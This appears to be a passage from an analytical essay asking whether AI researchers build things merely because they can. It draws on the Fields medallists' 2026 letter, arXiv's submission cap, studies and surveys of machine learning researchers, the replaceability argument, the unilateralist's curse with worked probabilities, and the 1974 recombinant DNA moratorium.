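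The article is also evidence that the market isn't solely to blame. The professors saw commercial pressure as a source of caution and thought academic freedom would let the work go ahead. One opinion article can't show how many academics agree, but its authors evidently expected their colleagues to find the argument acceptable.

### The Fields medallists' objection

Mathematicians raised a different objection in 2026, when AI systems began to solve some of their most famous problems. On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The work took 88 hours and used thousands of AI agents in parallel, each able to carry out long tasks on its own. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026), the announcement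 came hours after the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpoge released AI-assisted work on related equations. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of seizing on the problem after hearing of their research and of copying their approach. OpenAI denied having had access to their work.

Three days later, Terence Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration he had signed with 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many areas, but objected to companies using those problems as benchmarks, because they regard a solution as a means to understanding. When people solve a famous problem, others spend years discussing and simplifying the new ideas, until a student can learn them from a textbook. The medallists complained that AI companies often rush to announce solutions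 without properly describing the method or the earlier work behind it. They feared that mass-producing answers could "destroy fertile ground".

The medallists were describing the weakness of any benchmark. While only people solved such problems, a solution was good evidence that somebody had understood something new. Companies that aim at the solution itself can get one without anyone gaining that understanding. The medallists' complaint is partly about feasibility, since they deny that being able to solve a problem is reason enough to solve it this way. But they were mainly concerned with harm to mathematics and other intellectual work, not with dangerous technology, and they blamed companies' goals. Their complaint fits the competition view at least as well as the view that a norm among researchers is responsible.

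*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people signed the document within a week. One response is by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, who thought the document's objections would "not age well". Mathematicians have long accepted computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb. Nguyen expected groups of people to work out what an AI's proof means, as they already do with difficult human proofs.

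Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed that mathematics faced a crisis but didn't sign the letter. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) explained that some mathematicians solve problems mainly in order to understand, while others seek understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He didn't want to tell the problem-solvers, himself included, that their temperament was wrong. His objection matters for anyone who wants to replace the do-ability norm, because it is easier to agree that "we can" isn't a sufficient reason than to agree on what would be.

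Other mathematicians had made the link to feasibility more directly. In June, more than 150 backed the Leiden Declaration on AI and mathematics. IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, a summary of the declaration, warns that the discipline may lose control of its agenda when technical feasibility or commercial interests shape research. The Straits Times' *Mathematicians say ‘don't believe hype’ on AI capabilities* reported that the signatories feared mathematicians would crowd into problems that suit the new tools and neglect the rest. The signatories also urged mathematicians to consider the ethical consequences of their research and to withdraw from harmful work. That summer, Tao similarly told the Simons Foundation, for *AI Will Be Top of Mind at ICM, Math’s Biggest Conference* (2026), that mathematicians should keep all their broader goals in view, "not just the ones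 that can be efficiently resolved by computers".

### When agents make more projects do-able

The scientists Fujimura studied left many problems alone because they lacked the time, skill or staff. AI agents are removing some of those limits. Avasthi (2026), a critic of restrictions on AI-assisted papers, writes that a researcher who leaves agents running analyses overnight can go from a question to a result in days instead of months.

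The effect is visible at arXiv, where researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers before journals or conferences accept them. Monthly submissions roughly doubled from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in September 2026. Submissions to its AI category grew more than sixfold in those last two years. Boboris (2026), writing for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that there used to be a practical limit to how many papers a person could produce, so volunteer moderators had to restrain only the few people who far exceeded it. AI tools had put that limit in doubt, and the September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

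arXiv therefore limited each submitter to two papers a month from October 1, as a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit, but a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, according to The Insider (2026). A team of five could still submit ten papers a month by taking turns. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported that arXiv received about 42,000 submissions in October, more than in September. The total doesn't show whether co-authors were taking turns or more people were submitting.

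Avasthi objects that the cap ties the amount of science on record to moderators' time instead of to how much science people are doing. This is a fair description, because when agents do more of the analysis, the attention of people who can check a result becomes the scarce resource. In Fujimura's terms, the main obstacle has moved from the experiment to the social world.

Lack of time used to stop harmful projects along with useful ones. Suppose a group has 20 promising ideas a year and time for four of them, and that one idea in 20 would do serious harm. If the group doesn't consider harm when it chooses, it will carry out a harmful project about once every five years. If AI agents let it pursue all 20, it will carry out one every year, even though its attitude to risk hasn't changed. To get back to one harmful project in five years, it would have to recognise and drop four out of five harmful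 ideas.

The group would also complete five times as many useful projects, which anyone who favours building first will count as a large gain. Agents don't make everything cheap, however. The university group that wanted a 70-billion-parameter model would still have to rent chips, and a biologist would still need materials and a laboratory. Mathematics and software will be the first fields where feasibility stops filtering out projects, because a computer can do most of the work. Software includes some risky AI research, such as finding ways around a published model's safeguards.

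arXiv designed its cap on papers to protect moderators' time, so the cap doesn't replace the lost filter. It applies equally to a thin paper, a careful safety study and instructions for misuse, and a group with one dangerous result needs only one submission. Agents could also help, for example by drafting an analysis of possible misuse before a project starts. That would take little extra work, but most groups probably won't bother unless a supervisor, funder or conference expects one.

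## What studies of papers and researchers show

Several teams have studied whether people in machine learning expect one another to consider harm before they build something. Some read papers to see what reasons researchers gave for their work, and others interviewed or surveyed researchers. Papers can show what researchers are able to leave out and still succeed, but finding out whether they think feasibility is reason enough to build something requires asking them.

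### What influential papers leave out

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and labelled more than 3,500 sentences by the qualities that the papers' authors treated as desirable.

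In 96% of the papers, the authors emphasised performance. They also often praised their work for applying to new data or tasks (89%), for efficiency (84%) and for novelty (77%). None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. In 68% of the papers, the authors didn't mention any social need the research might meet. In another 17% they named a need without explaining how the work would help, in 11% they gave some explanation, and in 4% they gave a rigorous one.

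Of the 100 papers, one discussed possible harm, another mentioned it, and the other 98 did neither. Some of those 98 were about identifying people in images, swapping faces or generating video, although other researchers had already written a good deal about facial surveillance and deepfakes.

This is strong evidence that the field didn't require a successful machine learning paper to say what the work was for or whom it might hurt. Reviewers accepted these papers, and thousands of researchers cited them. The labelling also seems fairly reliable, since pairs of readers labelled 40% of the papers and agreed well on how far each one discussed harm.

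Corporate influence can't fully explain why these papers so rarely mention harm. The share with an author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. But only two of the 100 papers mentioned harm at all, so such mentions must have been rare in the earlier years too, when most papers had no company author.

Researchers may consider harms without mentioning them in a paper, though. Conference papers are short, and researchers write them to satisfy technical reviewers, so a group could have argued about surveillance for weeks and not mentioned it in the paper. Many of the papers studied were also about general methods, such as faster ways to train a model, which have no obvious victim. And Birhane and colleagues did not compare machine learning with other sciences. If 98% of the most cited papers in chemistry also don't mention harm, the result reflects how scientists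 write papers more than a norm peculiar to AI.

The result is also dated, because all these papers appeared before NeurIPS began asking for broader impact statements in 2020. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (2025) reports that such measures have raised awareness, but that researchers are still a long way from making social questions a substantive part of their work. A repeat of the count today would be harder to interpret, because an author who mentions harm may only be following the conference's instructions.

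In *Computer-Vision Research Powers Surveillance Technology*, Kalluri and colleagues (2025) examined papers on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and the patents that cited them. Most of these documents described techniques for targeting human bodies or body parts. The number of papers linked to patents that enable surveillance was five times as high in the 2010s as in the 1990s. The team also found that authors often avoided mentioning people directly, for example by calling them "objects".

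Computer vision grew enormously over those decades, so part of the fivefold increase probably reflects the larger number of papers. A patent also isn't a product, and a citation in one doesn't show what the original researchers intended. Still, the study weakens one excuse for silence, because someone who worked on recognising people in the 2010s could have looked up what earlier work of the same kind had led to.

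### A larger count with a cruder method

In *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025), Jiang, August and colleagues tried to extend this work to a much larger sample of 226,600 abstracts, published between 2013 and 2022 in 86 conferences and journals across 32 areas of computer science. They defined ten values, including performance, novelty, usability, ethics and effects on society, then labelled 1,032 sentences by hand and used them to develop and test word lists for detecting each value automatically.

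The study found that researchers in computer vision and related fields emphasised performance, novelty and methods that work in many settings. Researchers in fields that combine computing with another discipline, such as computational biology or computing ethics, were less likely to talk about novelty and efficiency and more likely to mention openness. In AI, discussion of seven of the ten values increased over the decade.

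The variation shows that people with similar technical training can present their work quite differently, so working in computing doesn't require an emphasis on performance. The general increase is harder to interpret, since authors may simply have become better at advertising their work.

Using word lists to label the larger sample introduced errors. On a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, the lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88. The team tested them on 30% of the labelled sentences, or about 310. If only one sentence in 20 mentioned effects on society, the score for that value would depend on about 15 examples. Birhane and colleagues had also tried automatic labelling, and found that it favoured values that are easy to spot and missed those that authors expressed subtly. Researchers are also unlikely to discuss harm in abstracts. So this study is more useful for comparing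 fields than for finding out how many researchers consider the consequences of their work.

### Benefits that nobody has to defend

Authors who say nothing about harm may still promise benefits. Kou, Calacci and Lin (2025) argue in *Dead Zone of Accountability* that machine learning researchers often make "social claims", statements about how their methods will help society, and rarely have to defend them. One of their examples is a paper that described face recognition as a convenient and non-intrusive way to identify people. They contrast this with Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition error.

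Kou and colleagues use the term "dead zone of accountability" for the parts of a research field, such as its methods, measures and institutions, that resist scrutiny. They think one cause is the belief that a machine learning researcher's job is to build models that perform well and to share code so that others can check the results, while studying the effects on society is someone else's job. A reviewer will therefore ask for proof that a program is 2% more accurate, but not that it will help hospitals.

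Their argument suggests a more precise charge against the field, that researchers do give reasons beyond feasibility but can give them just for show. Birhane and colleagues' finding that 17% of papers mentioned a social need without explaining how the research would meet it fits this charge. Giving reasons for show differs from believing that feasibility is reason enough, because people who believed that wouldn't need to mention a benefit. Authors presumably mention benefits because they expect funders or readers to care.

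Kou and colleagues are arguing for a change and did not measure how often social claims turn out to be false. They describe one exception, a conference on innovative applications of AI. For more than three decades, it has asked for systems already in use with measurable benefits, and its papers usually offer more varied evidence than benchmark scores. So AI researchers can give reasons for their work when a conference demands them. It would be harder to demand this of theoretical work, which might have hundreds of uses or none. Kou and colleagues think that even theorists make implicit claims about society and should spell them out, but requiring this might well produce more claims made only for show.

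### The engineering mindset

Interviews can get closer than papers to what researchers think. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy* (2022), Nathan and Hyams interviewed 15 people about technologies that could cause deaths and destruction on a global scale. The interviewees worked on AI or biotechnology in universities, companies and civil society groups. About half worked on AI, and more than a third were at the top of their field. Four-fifths were in the United States and the rest were in the European Union. The paper was submitted in January 2021, so the interviews took place well before ChatGPT was released.

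Nathan and Hyams grouped what they heard into four themes and called the first the "engineering mindset". One AI researcher was happiest when "just focusing on understanding and building stuff". Another would have preferred never to think about policy, which he found boring and distressing. A third said that people like him didn't care much about applications because they were curious about what thinking is. Nathan and Hyams concluded that this curiosity can crowd out interest in rules and consequences. They don't describe the mindset as a lack of concern. Scientists enjoy their work partly because experiments give them answers, which politics seldom does.

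Interviewees treated an interest in governance as a personal preference, which is the most important observation for the do-ability norm. One epidemiologist recognised that governance was important but left it to people with a passion for it. If considering the consequences is a personal preference, scientists can justify building something simply because it is interesting and feasible. Under this permissive version of the norm, researchers don't have to ask whether they should build something, though they have no obligation to build whatever they can.

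One interviewee feared that a public warning about a destructive and easily accessible technology would make people want to explore it, because "this is what academics do". That is close to the norm critics describe, but it is one person's opinion about how other people behave.

The second theme was self-government, which one AI researcher said was the only kind of governance that seemed to be happening. A biologist complained that scientists in the field couldn't get anybody else to govern them. Several interviewees praised a voluntary group of companies that make DNA to order and screen what customers ask for, although the group covered only about 80% of orders. A scientist who helped set it up had faced opponents who argued that a company would bear no responsibility if it sold smallpox to a customer who then released it. When interviewees talked about self-government, they almost always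 meant government by experts and rarely thought of including the people a technology would affect.

Nathan and Hyams called their third theme "pure incentives" because interviewees mostly explained research culture by money and careers. For example, one said that technical experts who went to Washington to work on policy often returned to California for the salaries. This supports the view that competition and money are the main drivers. But interviewees were less critical of academic incentives than of commercial ones. When pressed on how to make the technology safer at an early stage, a senior academic who also worked on AI in industry hesitated and then suggested regulating big technology companies. People may more easily see bad incentives in other institutions than in their own.

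The fourth theme, "norms and persuasion", covered moral reasons and fashions. One successful biologist said he didn't try to convince anybody and preferred to look for arrangements that benefited everyone. When the interviewer pointed out that something must once have convinced him, he laughed and agreed. Another interviewee wanted more research on predicting what a piece of DNA does from its sequence, which would help companies screen orders, but funders preferred "sexier" projects, such as new materials. In that case, the field was neglecting protective work because it was dull, even though researchers might have been able to do it.

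### Everyone else is the problem

Many of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed said their colleagues had little interest in governance, then discussed it enthusiastically themselves. They proposed certificates for DNA companies, changes to what journals publish, and audit trails for large data transfers. Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "exceptionalism" because each person seemed to be an exception to the rule.

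Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations for why their interviewees seemed to care more about policy than they thought their colleagues did. Scientists may care more about policy than they admit to one another, so the interviewees misjudged their colleagues. Or the interviewees may have been right about their colleagues but unusual themselves, because people who care about policy are more likely to agree to an interview about it. The second explanation is quite plausible because Nathan and Hyams recruited partly through their own contacts and people those contacts suggested. They warn against drawing general conclusions from either explanation.

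Interviewees also tended to worry about fields next to their own. A researcher who had seen DNA companies develop rules for screening was amazed to find no such rules in the design of new proteins. Nathan and Hyams call this pattern "Collingridge misalignment", after the Collingridge dilemma. The scientists who could steer a technology early on disregard their influence, while scientists in neighbouring fields worry about the technology but can't do much about it. If this is common, a field could be full of people who think carefully about danger but not about the dangers of their own projects.

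Fifteen interviews can't show how common the norm is. They are also, in a sense, poor evidence that it exists, because the interviewees criticised it so readily. Much of what they said about disregard for consequences was about other people, and if each of them was describing the others, the careless majority might not exist.

### Important, but seldom done

For *That's important, but*, Do, Pang and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 computer scientists at ten research-intensive North American universities about their own projects. Nine worked mainly in AI or related areas, and all 20 did applied research that could lead to systems for the public. Half were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers and half were professors. The interviews covered every kind of unintended effect on society, from offensive content to surveillance, so they weren't specifically about catastrophe.

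All 20 researchers in the study by Do and colleagues said that researchers should consider the unintended effects of their work throughout a project, yet the study found that none did so proactively. Ten said they didn't spend enough time on it, and four said they spent none. They usually thought about it when a form required them to, or after something had gone wrong. Eighteen recalled research of theirs that had unintended effects. One released a demonstration expecting few people to try it, then spent nights fixing the system after the public submitted more than a million inputs designed to make it fail.

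The interviewees gave several reasons for not considering the possible effects of their work. Some relied on university ethics boards, although these don't assess how a finished technology affects society. Others thought that good intentions made harm unlikely, or that nobody would use their prototypes. Students assumed that their supervisors would notice problems, while some professors assumed that students had learned about ethics in class. Many said they lacked a method for anticipating effects, and none used the existing tools for brainstorming about them.

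Interviewees also talked about pressure to publish. One assistant professor admitted to thinking, "I don't want to stop", because he wanted to get the results. Curiosity seems to have kept him from considering other questions, but he could equally have been worried about his career. Another interviewee had worked on a computer vision project that made it easier for the US National Security Agency to spy on people. The interviewee hadn't anticipated this, but later accepted it because "that is kind of why they were funding us". Here the sponsor's money seems to explain more than a love of building does.

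None of the 20 interviewees looked ahead, but even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with about 14% of researchers doing so. The chance of missing all of them in 20 interviews would be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The sample was not random, and researchers at less research-intensive universities or outside North America may behave differently. All 20 also had reason to say that consequences matter, since few people would tell an interviewer otherwise. Their admissions that they neglected consequences are more credible because they were embarrassing.

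"None" may also be slightly too strong. One doctoral student proposed an idea early on that the supervisor turned down because it could have harmful uses, so somebody in the laboratory had looked ahead, even if the student hadn't. Critics say researchers don't make this kind of decision. Three interviewees said that they had ended a project or dropped an idea because of unintended effects, though Do and colleagues don't say how many ideas the others had kept.

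### What researchers say in surveys

Surveys reach more people, but their results depend heavily on wording. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. They received 480 completed responses and analysed the 327 from people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues. This group was about 5% of all the researchers who had done so. Americans made up 58% of the group but 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and almost three-quarters of the group worked in academia.

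*Thorny Roses* (2023), a study of misuse in natural language processing, reports that 59% of 327 researchers surveyed agreed that it is unethical to build and publicly release a system that people can easily use in harmful ways. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so a majority of researchers like those who answered probably agreed. Those who agreed did not think that being able to build such a system was enough to justify building and releasing it.

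However, *Thorny Roses* describes the question as whether it is unethical to "build" such systems, using Michael and colleagues' short label. Respondents saw the full statement, which was about building and releasing them. Someone could agree with it and still think that researchers may build anything they keep in the laboratory. About four in ten of those who took a side rejected even this statement, though some may have been thinking of useful tools that criminals can also exploit, such as a translation program. A better question would have asked about a system with no clear benefit.

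In a 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences, 59% thought that the field's institutions should review work for potential harm before publication. Supporting such a review doesn't commit researchers to changing their own projects, since they may expect those projects to pass.

Michael and colleagues asked respondents for their own views and for the share of their colleagues who would agree, which is especially useful for studying norms. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree that larger versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% agreed. They also overestimated their colleagues' faith in benchmarks. Two-thirds thought that most research in their field was of dubious scientific value, 19 percentage points more than respondents had predicted.

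So researchers can badly misjudge one another's views, which makes Nathan and Hyams's first explanation of exceptionalism more believable. Respondents did correctly expect the field to be divided over whether language models understand language. But when they were wrong, they tended to overestimate their colleagues' enthusiasm for the dominant way of working.

Misjudging what colleagues think could keep a norm alive after most people had stopped believing in it. Suppose that in a group of ten, seven would like to hear a reason beyond feasibility before starting a project, but each thinks only two or three others would. Nobody asks for fear of seeming awkward, and everyone takes the silence as further evidence that the others don't care. The shared expectation would be real even though most members disagreed with it. If this were true of machine learning, publishing survey results on researchers'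 views might do more good than lecturing them on ethics.

### The newest survey

In the largest recent survey, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues questioned 4,260 AI researchers in more than 90 countries in the summer of 2024. They released the first results in 2025 and published their analysis, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, in March 2026. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out that the answers predate reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The survey also took place long before AI agents wrote most of the code at a company such as Anthropic.

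The survey asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the survey team, took the results to suggest that researchers mostly weren't concerned about existential risk.

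But asking people for their greatest worry doesn't show what else worries them. A researcher who wrote "misinformation" might also think that AI could kill everyone. When Michael and colleagues asked directly, 36% of language researchers agreed that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Several respondents said the statement was too extreme and that they would have agreed with a milder version. The two surveys covered different people at different times, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but most of the gap between 3% and 36% probably comes from the different questions.

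A survey of researchers' worries is limited evidence about the norm of building whatever is feasible, mainly because it doesn't cover what they think justifies a project. Researchers could be very worried and keep building because they expect someone else to build the system anyway, or because they think their own project is harmless. They could also have few worries and still refuse to build a system when feasibility is the only reason to build it.

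### Why concern doesn't reach practice

Across these studies, researchers express more concern than their work reflects. Most of those surveyed objected to releasing systems that are easy to misuse, and all 20 people interviewed by Do and colleagues thought consequences were important. Yet hardly any influential papers mentioned harm, and hardly any of the interviewees looked for it in advance. The papers and the people come from different samples and years, so comparing them can't show whether individual researchers act against their stated views. The interviews are the best evidence of a gap between opinions and habits, because the same people described both.

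Critics can explain the gap by the norm, arguing that researchers know what they ought to say about ethics but keep building because the people who judge their work don't ask about it. The interviews are evidence of such a permissive norm, but they provide much less support for the idea that researchers consider feasibility a good enough reason to build something, since hardly anyone said this of themselves.

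Incentives can explain the gap just as well. Conferences reward benchmark scores, and an untenured professor who spends a month thinking about misuse has one month less to produce a paper. Some of Do's interviewees said roughly this. Blaming the system is a convenient excuse, but one full professor also said that junior colleagues sometimes lacked the time to think about these issues. Neither explanation accounts for the optimism of Michael and colleagues' respondents, large majorities of whom thought that research on language had been good for the world and would continue to be. People who believe that about their whole field may see no need to defend each project.

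These explanations call for different remedies. Better information might correct a mistaken belief about colleagues, and different rewards might ease a lack of time. Optimists would need evidence that work like theirs had caused harm. Do and colleagues recommend collecting and sharing cases of such harm. This would probably do little for a researcher who already knows the danger and feels unable to slow down.

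Most risky AI research now happens in companies, but Do and colleagues interviewed people at universities, and only 22% of Michael and colleagues' respondents worked in industry. The 2024 survey included people in industry, but industry includes far more than the few companies that train the most capable models. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter about slowing down work at those companies, but they chose to sign and were a small share of the staff. These studies don't show whether the habits of university researchers resemble those of the people who build frontier systems.

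### A study that could settle the matter

The most informative study would follow how research groups choose projects, including the ideas they abandon and never publish. It could recruit 100 groups at random from universities and companies in several countries, and ask each to log every project it seriously considered over two years. The groups would record why they dropped an idea when they dropped it, before they could revise their account. Outside experts who didn't know which projects had gone ahead would rate each one for interest, feasibility, cost and possible harm.

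If groups dropped harmful ideas no more often than harmless ones that were equally interesting, affordable and easy to carry out, critics would have good evidence that the groups ignore harm when making decisions. The critics would be wrong if the logs showed that groups regularly gave up attractive projects because of the danger, even if they rarely mentioned this in their papers.

Logs alone couldn't separate the effects of habit and competition, because the most dangerous projects may also have the most rivals. An experiment could separate them by asking researchers to read a description of a project, then say whether their group should start it and whether they think most of their colleagues would agree. The descriptions would be identical except that some, chosen at random, would mention a serious risk of misuse, and some would mention a rival close behind. The study would need about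 385 people for each version it compares to detect a fall in approval from 50% to 40% with reasonable confidence, so interviews with 15 or 20 people would be far too few.

If a warning about misuse made no difference even when there was no rival, that would be evidence of the norm. If the warning deterred people until they learned of a rival, competition would be the better explanation. If most people rejected the dangerous project but expected their colleagues to approve it, the field would have a norm that few of its members want. People may choose more responsibly in a hypothetical case than in the laboratory, so the experiment's results would need to be checked against the logs. The companies that train the largest models would have the most useful logs, but also the strongest commercial reasons to keep them private.

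## Whether holding back achieves anything

According to the replaceability argument, a research group that gives up a dangerous project achieves nothing, because another group will complete it. Many researchers expect this to happen. If the argument is right, it hardly matters whether AI researchers hold a do-ability norm, because a more cautious field would end up with the same technology.

### "Someone else will build it"

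The sociologist Robert Merton provided some of the best historical support for the argument. In the early 1960s he argued that it is normal in science for several people to make the same discovery independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 of these "multiples". Merton thought that many other discoveries would have become multiples if rival scientists hadn't stopped work when they heard that someone had beaten them. On his account, once a field has the necessary knowledge and enough people working on the problem, a discovery no longer depends on any particular person.

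Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He thought the discovery threatened mankind and at first told nobody, but he also assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were doing similar experiments. Within months, after war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told his colleagues, which helped to start Britain's atomic project.

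In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed a more general version called the "technological completion conjecture". According to this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. Even if nobody prioritizes a technology, general improvements in tools and knowledge will at some point make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

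The argument against holding back is strongest when less careful developers would take over. This concern was part of Anthropic's reasoning when it dropped its commitment to pause. Someone who accepts the argument has a reason to build even a system they wish nobody would build.

Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, rejects the argument that others will build a technology anyway, which he thinks researchers use to dismiss ethical concerns. He replies that people copy one another's moral behaviour, so a group that holds back may lead others to do the same. He also argues that major innovations are not inevitable, so researchers should say only that others might build the technology, not that they will.

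Hagendorff's evidence that restraint spreads is fairly weak for this purpose. The studies he cites include ones on how solar panels spread among households and how people might shift to sustainable diets. A household gains nothing when its neighbours decide against solar panels, but a company may gain customers when its rival holds back. Restraint could therefore spread within a university department but fail to spread between competing companies. Hagendorff also concedes that other institutes may make the same discovery at the same time and publish it, and that dangerous methods will often become available sooner or later, so he wants society to prepare for them as well.

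His point about likelihood is more persuasive, especially if we distinguish a technology being built eventually from our building it now. Bostrom's conjecture doesn't set a date. He accepts that funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive and on the laws and customs of the time. A capability can exist without anyone using it. The conjecture could also be false, because a technology might be too hard to develop even with unlimited time, or people might never develop it. To show that holding back is pointless, a researcher would need to show that someone else would build much the same thing at about the same time.

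Merton's own cases often fail that test. In about a fifth of his multiples, the discoveries came within a year of each other, but in about a third they were ten years or more apart. He also studied only discoveries that people had made, so his cases can't show how many possible discoveries nobody has made.

Suppose that an AI tool would do harm every year until defences against it are ready, which will take five years. If a group releases it now, the world is exposed for five years. If the group holds back, imagine a 70% chance that somebody else releases the tool two years later and a 30% chance that nobody does so before the defences are ready. The expected exposure is then

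0.7 × 3 = 2.1 years,

which is less than half as long. But if a rival is certain to release the same tool one month later, holding back shortens the exposure by less than 2%. In both cases the group could truthfully say that someone else would probably build the tool. The leading AI companies release similar systems within months of one another, so the replaceability argument is stronger for their next general model than for a researcher's unusual idea that nobody else is pursuing.

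Someone may also refuse to build something because they don't want to take part in the harm. Wiener refused to share his paper although he knew the aircraft company could get it from the government. The replaceability argument is about results, so it gives such a person no reason to change their mind.

### The unilateralist's curse

When many groups can each build something on their own, a harmful project may go ahead even if they all mean well, because the group that most overestimates the benefit acts. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and it makes harmful projects happen too often. It resembles the "winner's curse" at auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much, since everybody else thought the item was worth less.

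Take an AI project whose true value to the world is −1, so nobody should build it. Ten teams each estimate its value, and each estimate is the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A team goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which happens when its error is greater than 1. For a single team the chance of this is about 16%. The chance that at least one of the ten goes ahead is

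1 − (1 − 0.159)¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Each team judges the project correctly 84% of the time, yet somebody builds it 82% of the time.

Now suppose the teams adopt a norm of caution and go ahead only if they estimate the value at more than 0.5. A team then makes the mistake only if its error is greater than 1.5, which has a chance of about 6.7%. For ten teams, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls to

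1 − (1 − 0.067)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50.

The same calculation for other numbers of teams gives these chances that somebody builds the harmful project:

| Number of teams | Teams build if their estimate is above 0 | Teams build if their estimate is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 7% |
| 2 | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 58% | 29% |
| 10 | 82% | 50% |
| 30 | 99% | 87% |

The norm helps in every row, but it isn't enough when many teams can act. To bring ten teams' risk down to the 16% of a single team, the norm would have to require an estimate of about 1.1. Even with this strict norm, there would be a more than 99% chance that at least one of the ten teams would build a project whose true value was +1. But the teams also have to follow the norm. If five of the ten ignore the 0.5 requirement and build whenever their estimate is above zero, the chance of a mistake is 70%.

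A do-ability norm would have the opposite effect. If enthusiasm for a feasible project added 0.5 to every team's estimate, the risk would rise from 82% to more than 97% with ten teams, and from 29% to 52% with two. Norms can therefore make a large difference when only a few groups can build something, as with the most expensive AI models.

One team's decision to hold back reduces the risk less when many other teams could build the same project. If one of ten teams drops out, the chance that someone builds it falls only from 82% to 79%, but if one of two teams drops out, it falls from 29% to 16%. A researcher in a crowded field may be right that refusing alone changes little, but if all ten teams refused, nobody would build the project.

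These percentages hold only if the teams' errors are independent. AI teams that read the same papers and hire one another's staff will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, ten teams would be no more likely to go wrong than one. In the model, every team cares only about the common good. Real developers also want money and prestige, which would make some of them build a project even if they correctly judged it to be harmful.

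Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should be less ready to do so. These people might share what they know, or lower their own estimate of the action's value in case they are the most optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if errors are random and the true value is zero on average, two parties should each require an estimate of 0.54 before acting, and four parties should each require about 1.

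The parties could also vote. A majority of five teams would wrongly approve the harmful project above only about 3% of the time, compared with a 58% chance that at least one team would go ahead if each decided alone. But a vote among those able to build something leaves out anyone who never acquired the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. A vote among the leading AI companies would exclude nearly everyone who had decided against joining the race, as well as the people the technology would affect.

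Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle, because lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also think that people in earlier centuries deferred too much to authority, so a push towards acting alone may have helped. Modern scientists, by contrast, win prizes for being original and first. If so, a norm that makes scientists hesitate before acting against their colleagues' judgment is needed more now than it was then.

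### When biologists held back

In a letter published in July 1974, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to "voluntarily defer" some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been hurt, and the danger was uncertain. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until some 150 molecular biologists and a few others met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Researchers who broke it risked only their colleagues' disapproval, but Sundaram reports that, as far as anyone can know, they kept to it.

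Most of the work then resumed, with stricter precautions for experiments that seemed riskier, though the conference recommended deferring some experiments for longer. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the laboratories it funded, so a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants.

This is good evidence that researchers can hold a norm against doing everything feasible. They gave up scientifically worthwhile experiments they could have done, although no law required it. But their decisions were more about how to do the research safely than whether to do it. The conference left biological warfare and gene therapy off its agenda. The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the scientists had treated the issue as a technical problem and excluded questions about the purposes of the research.

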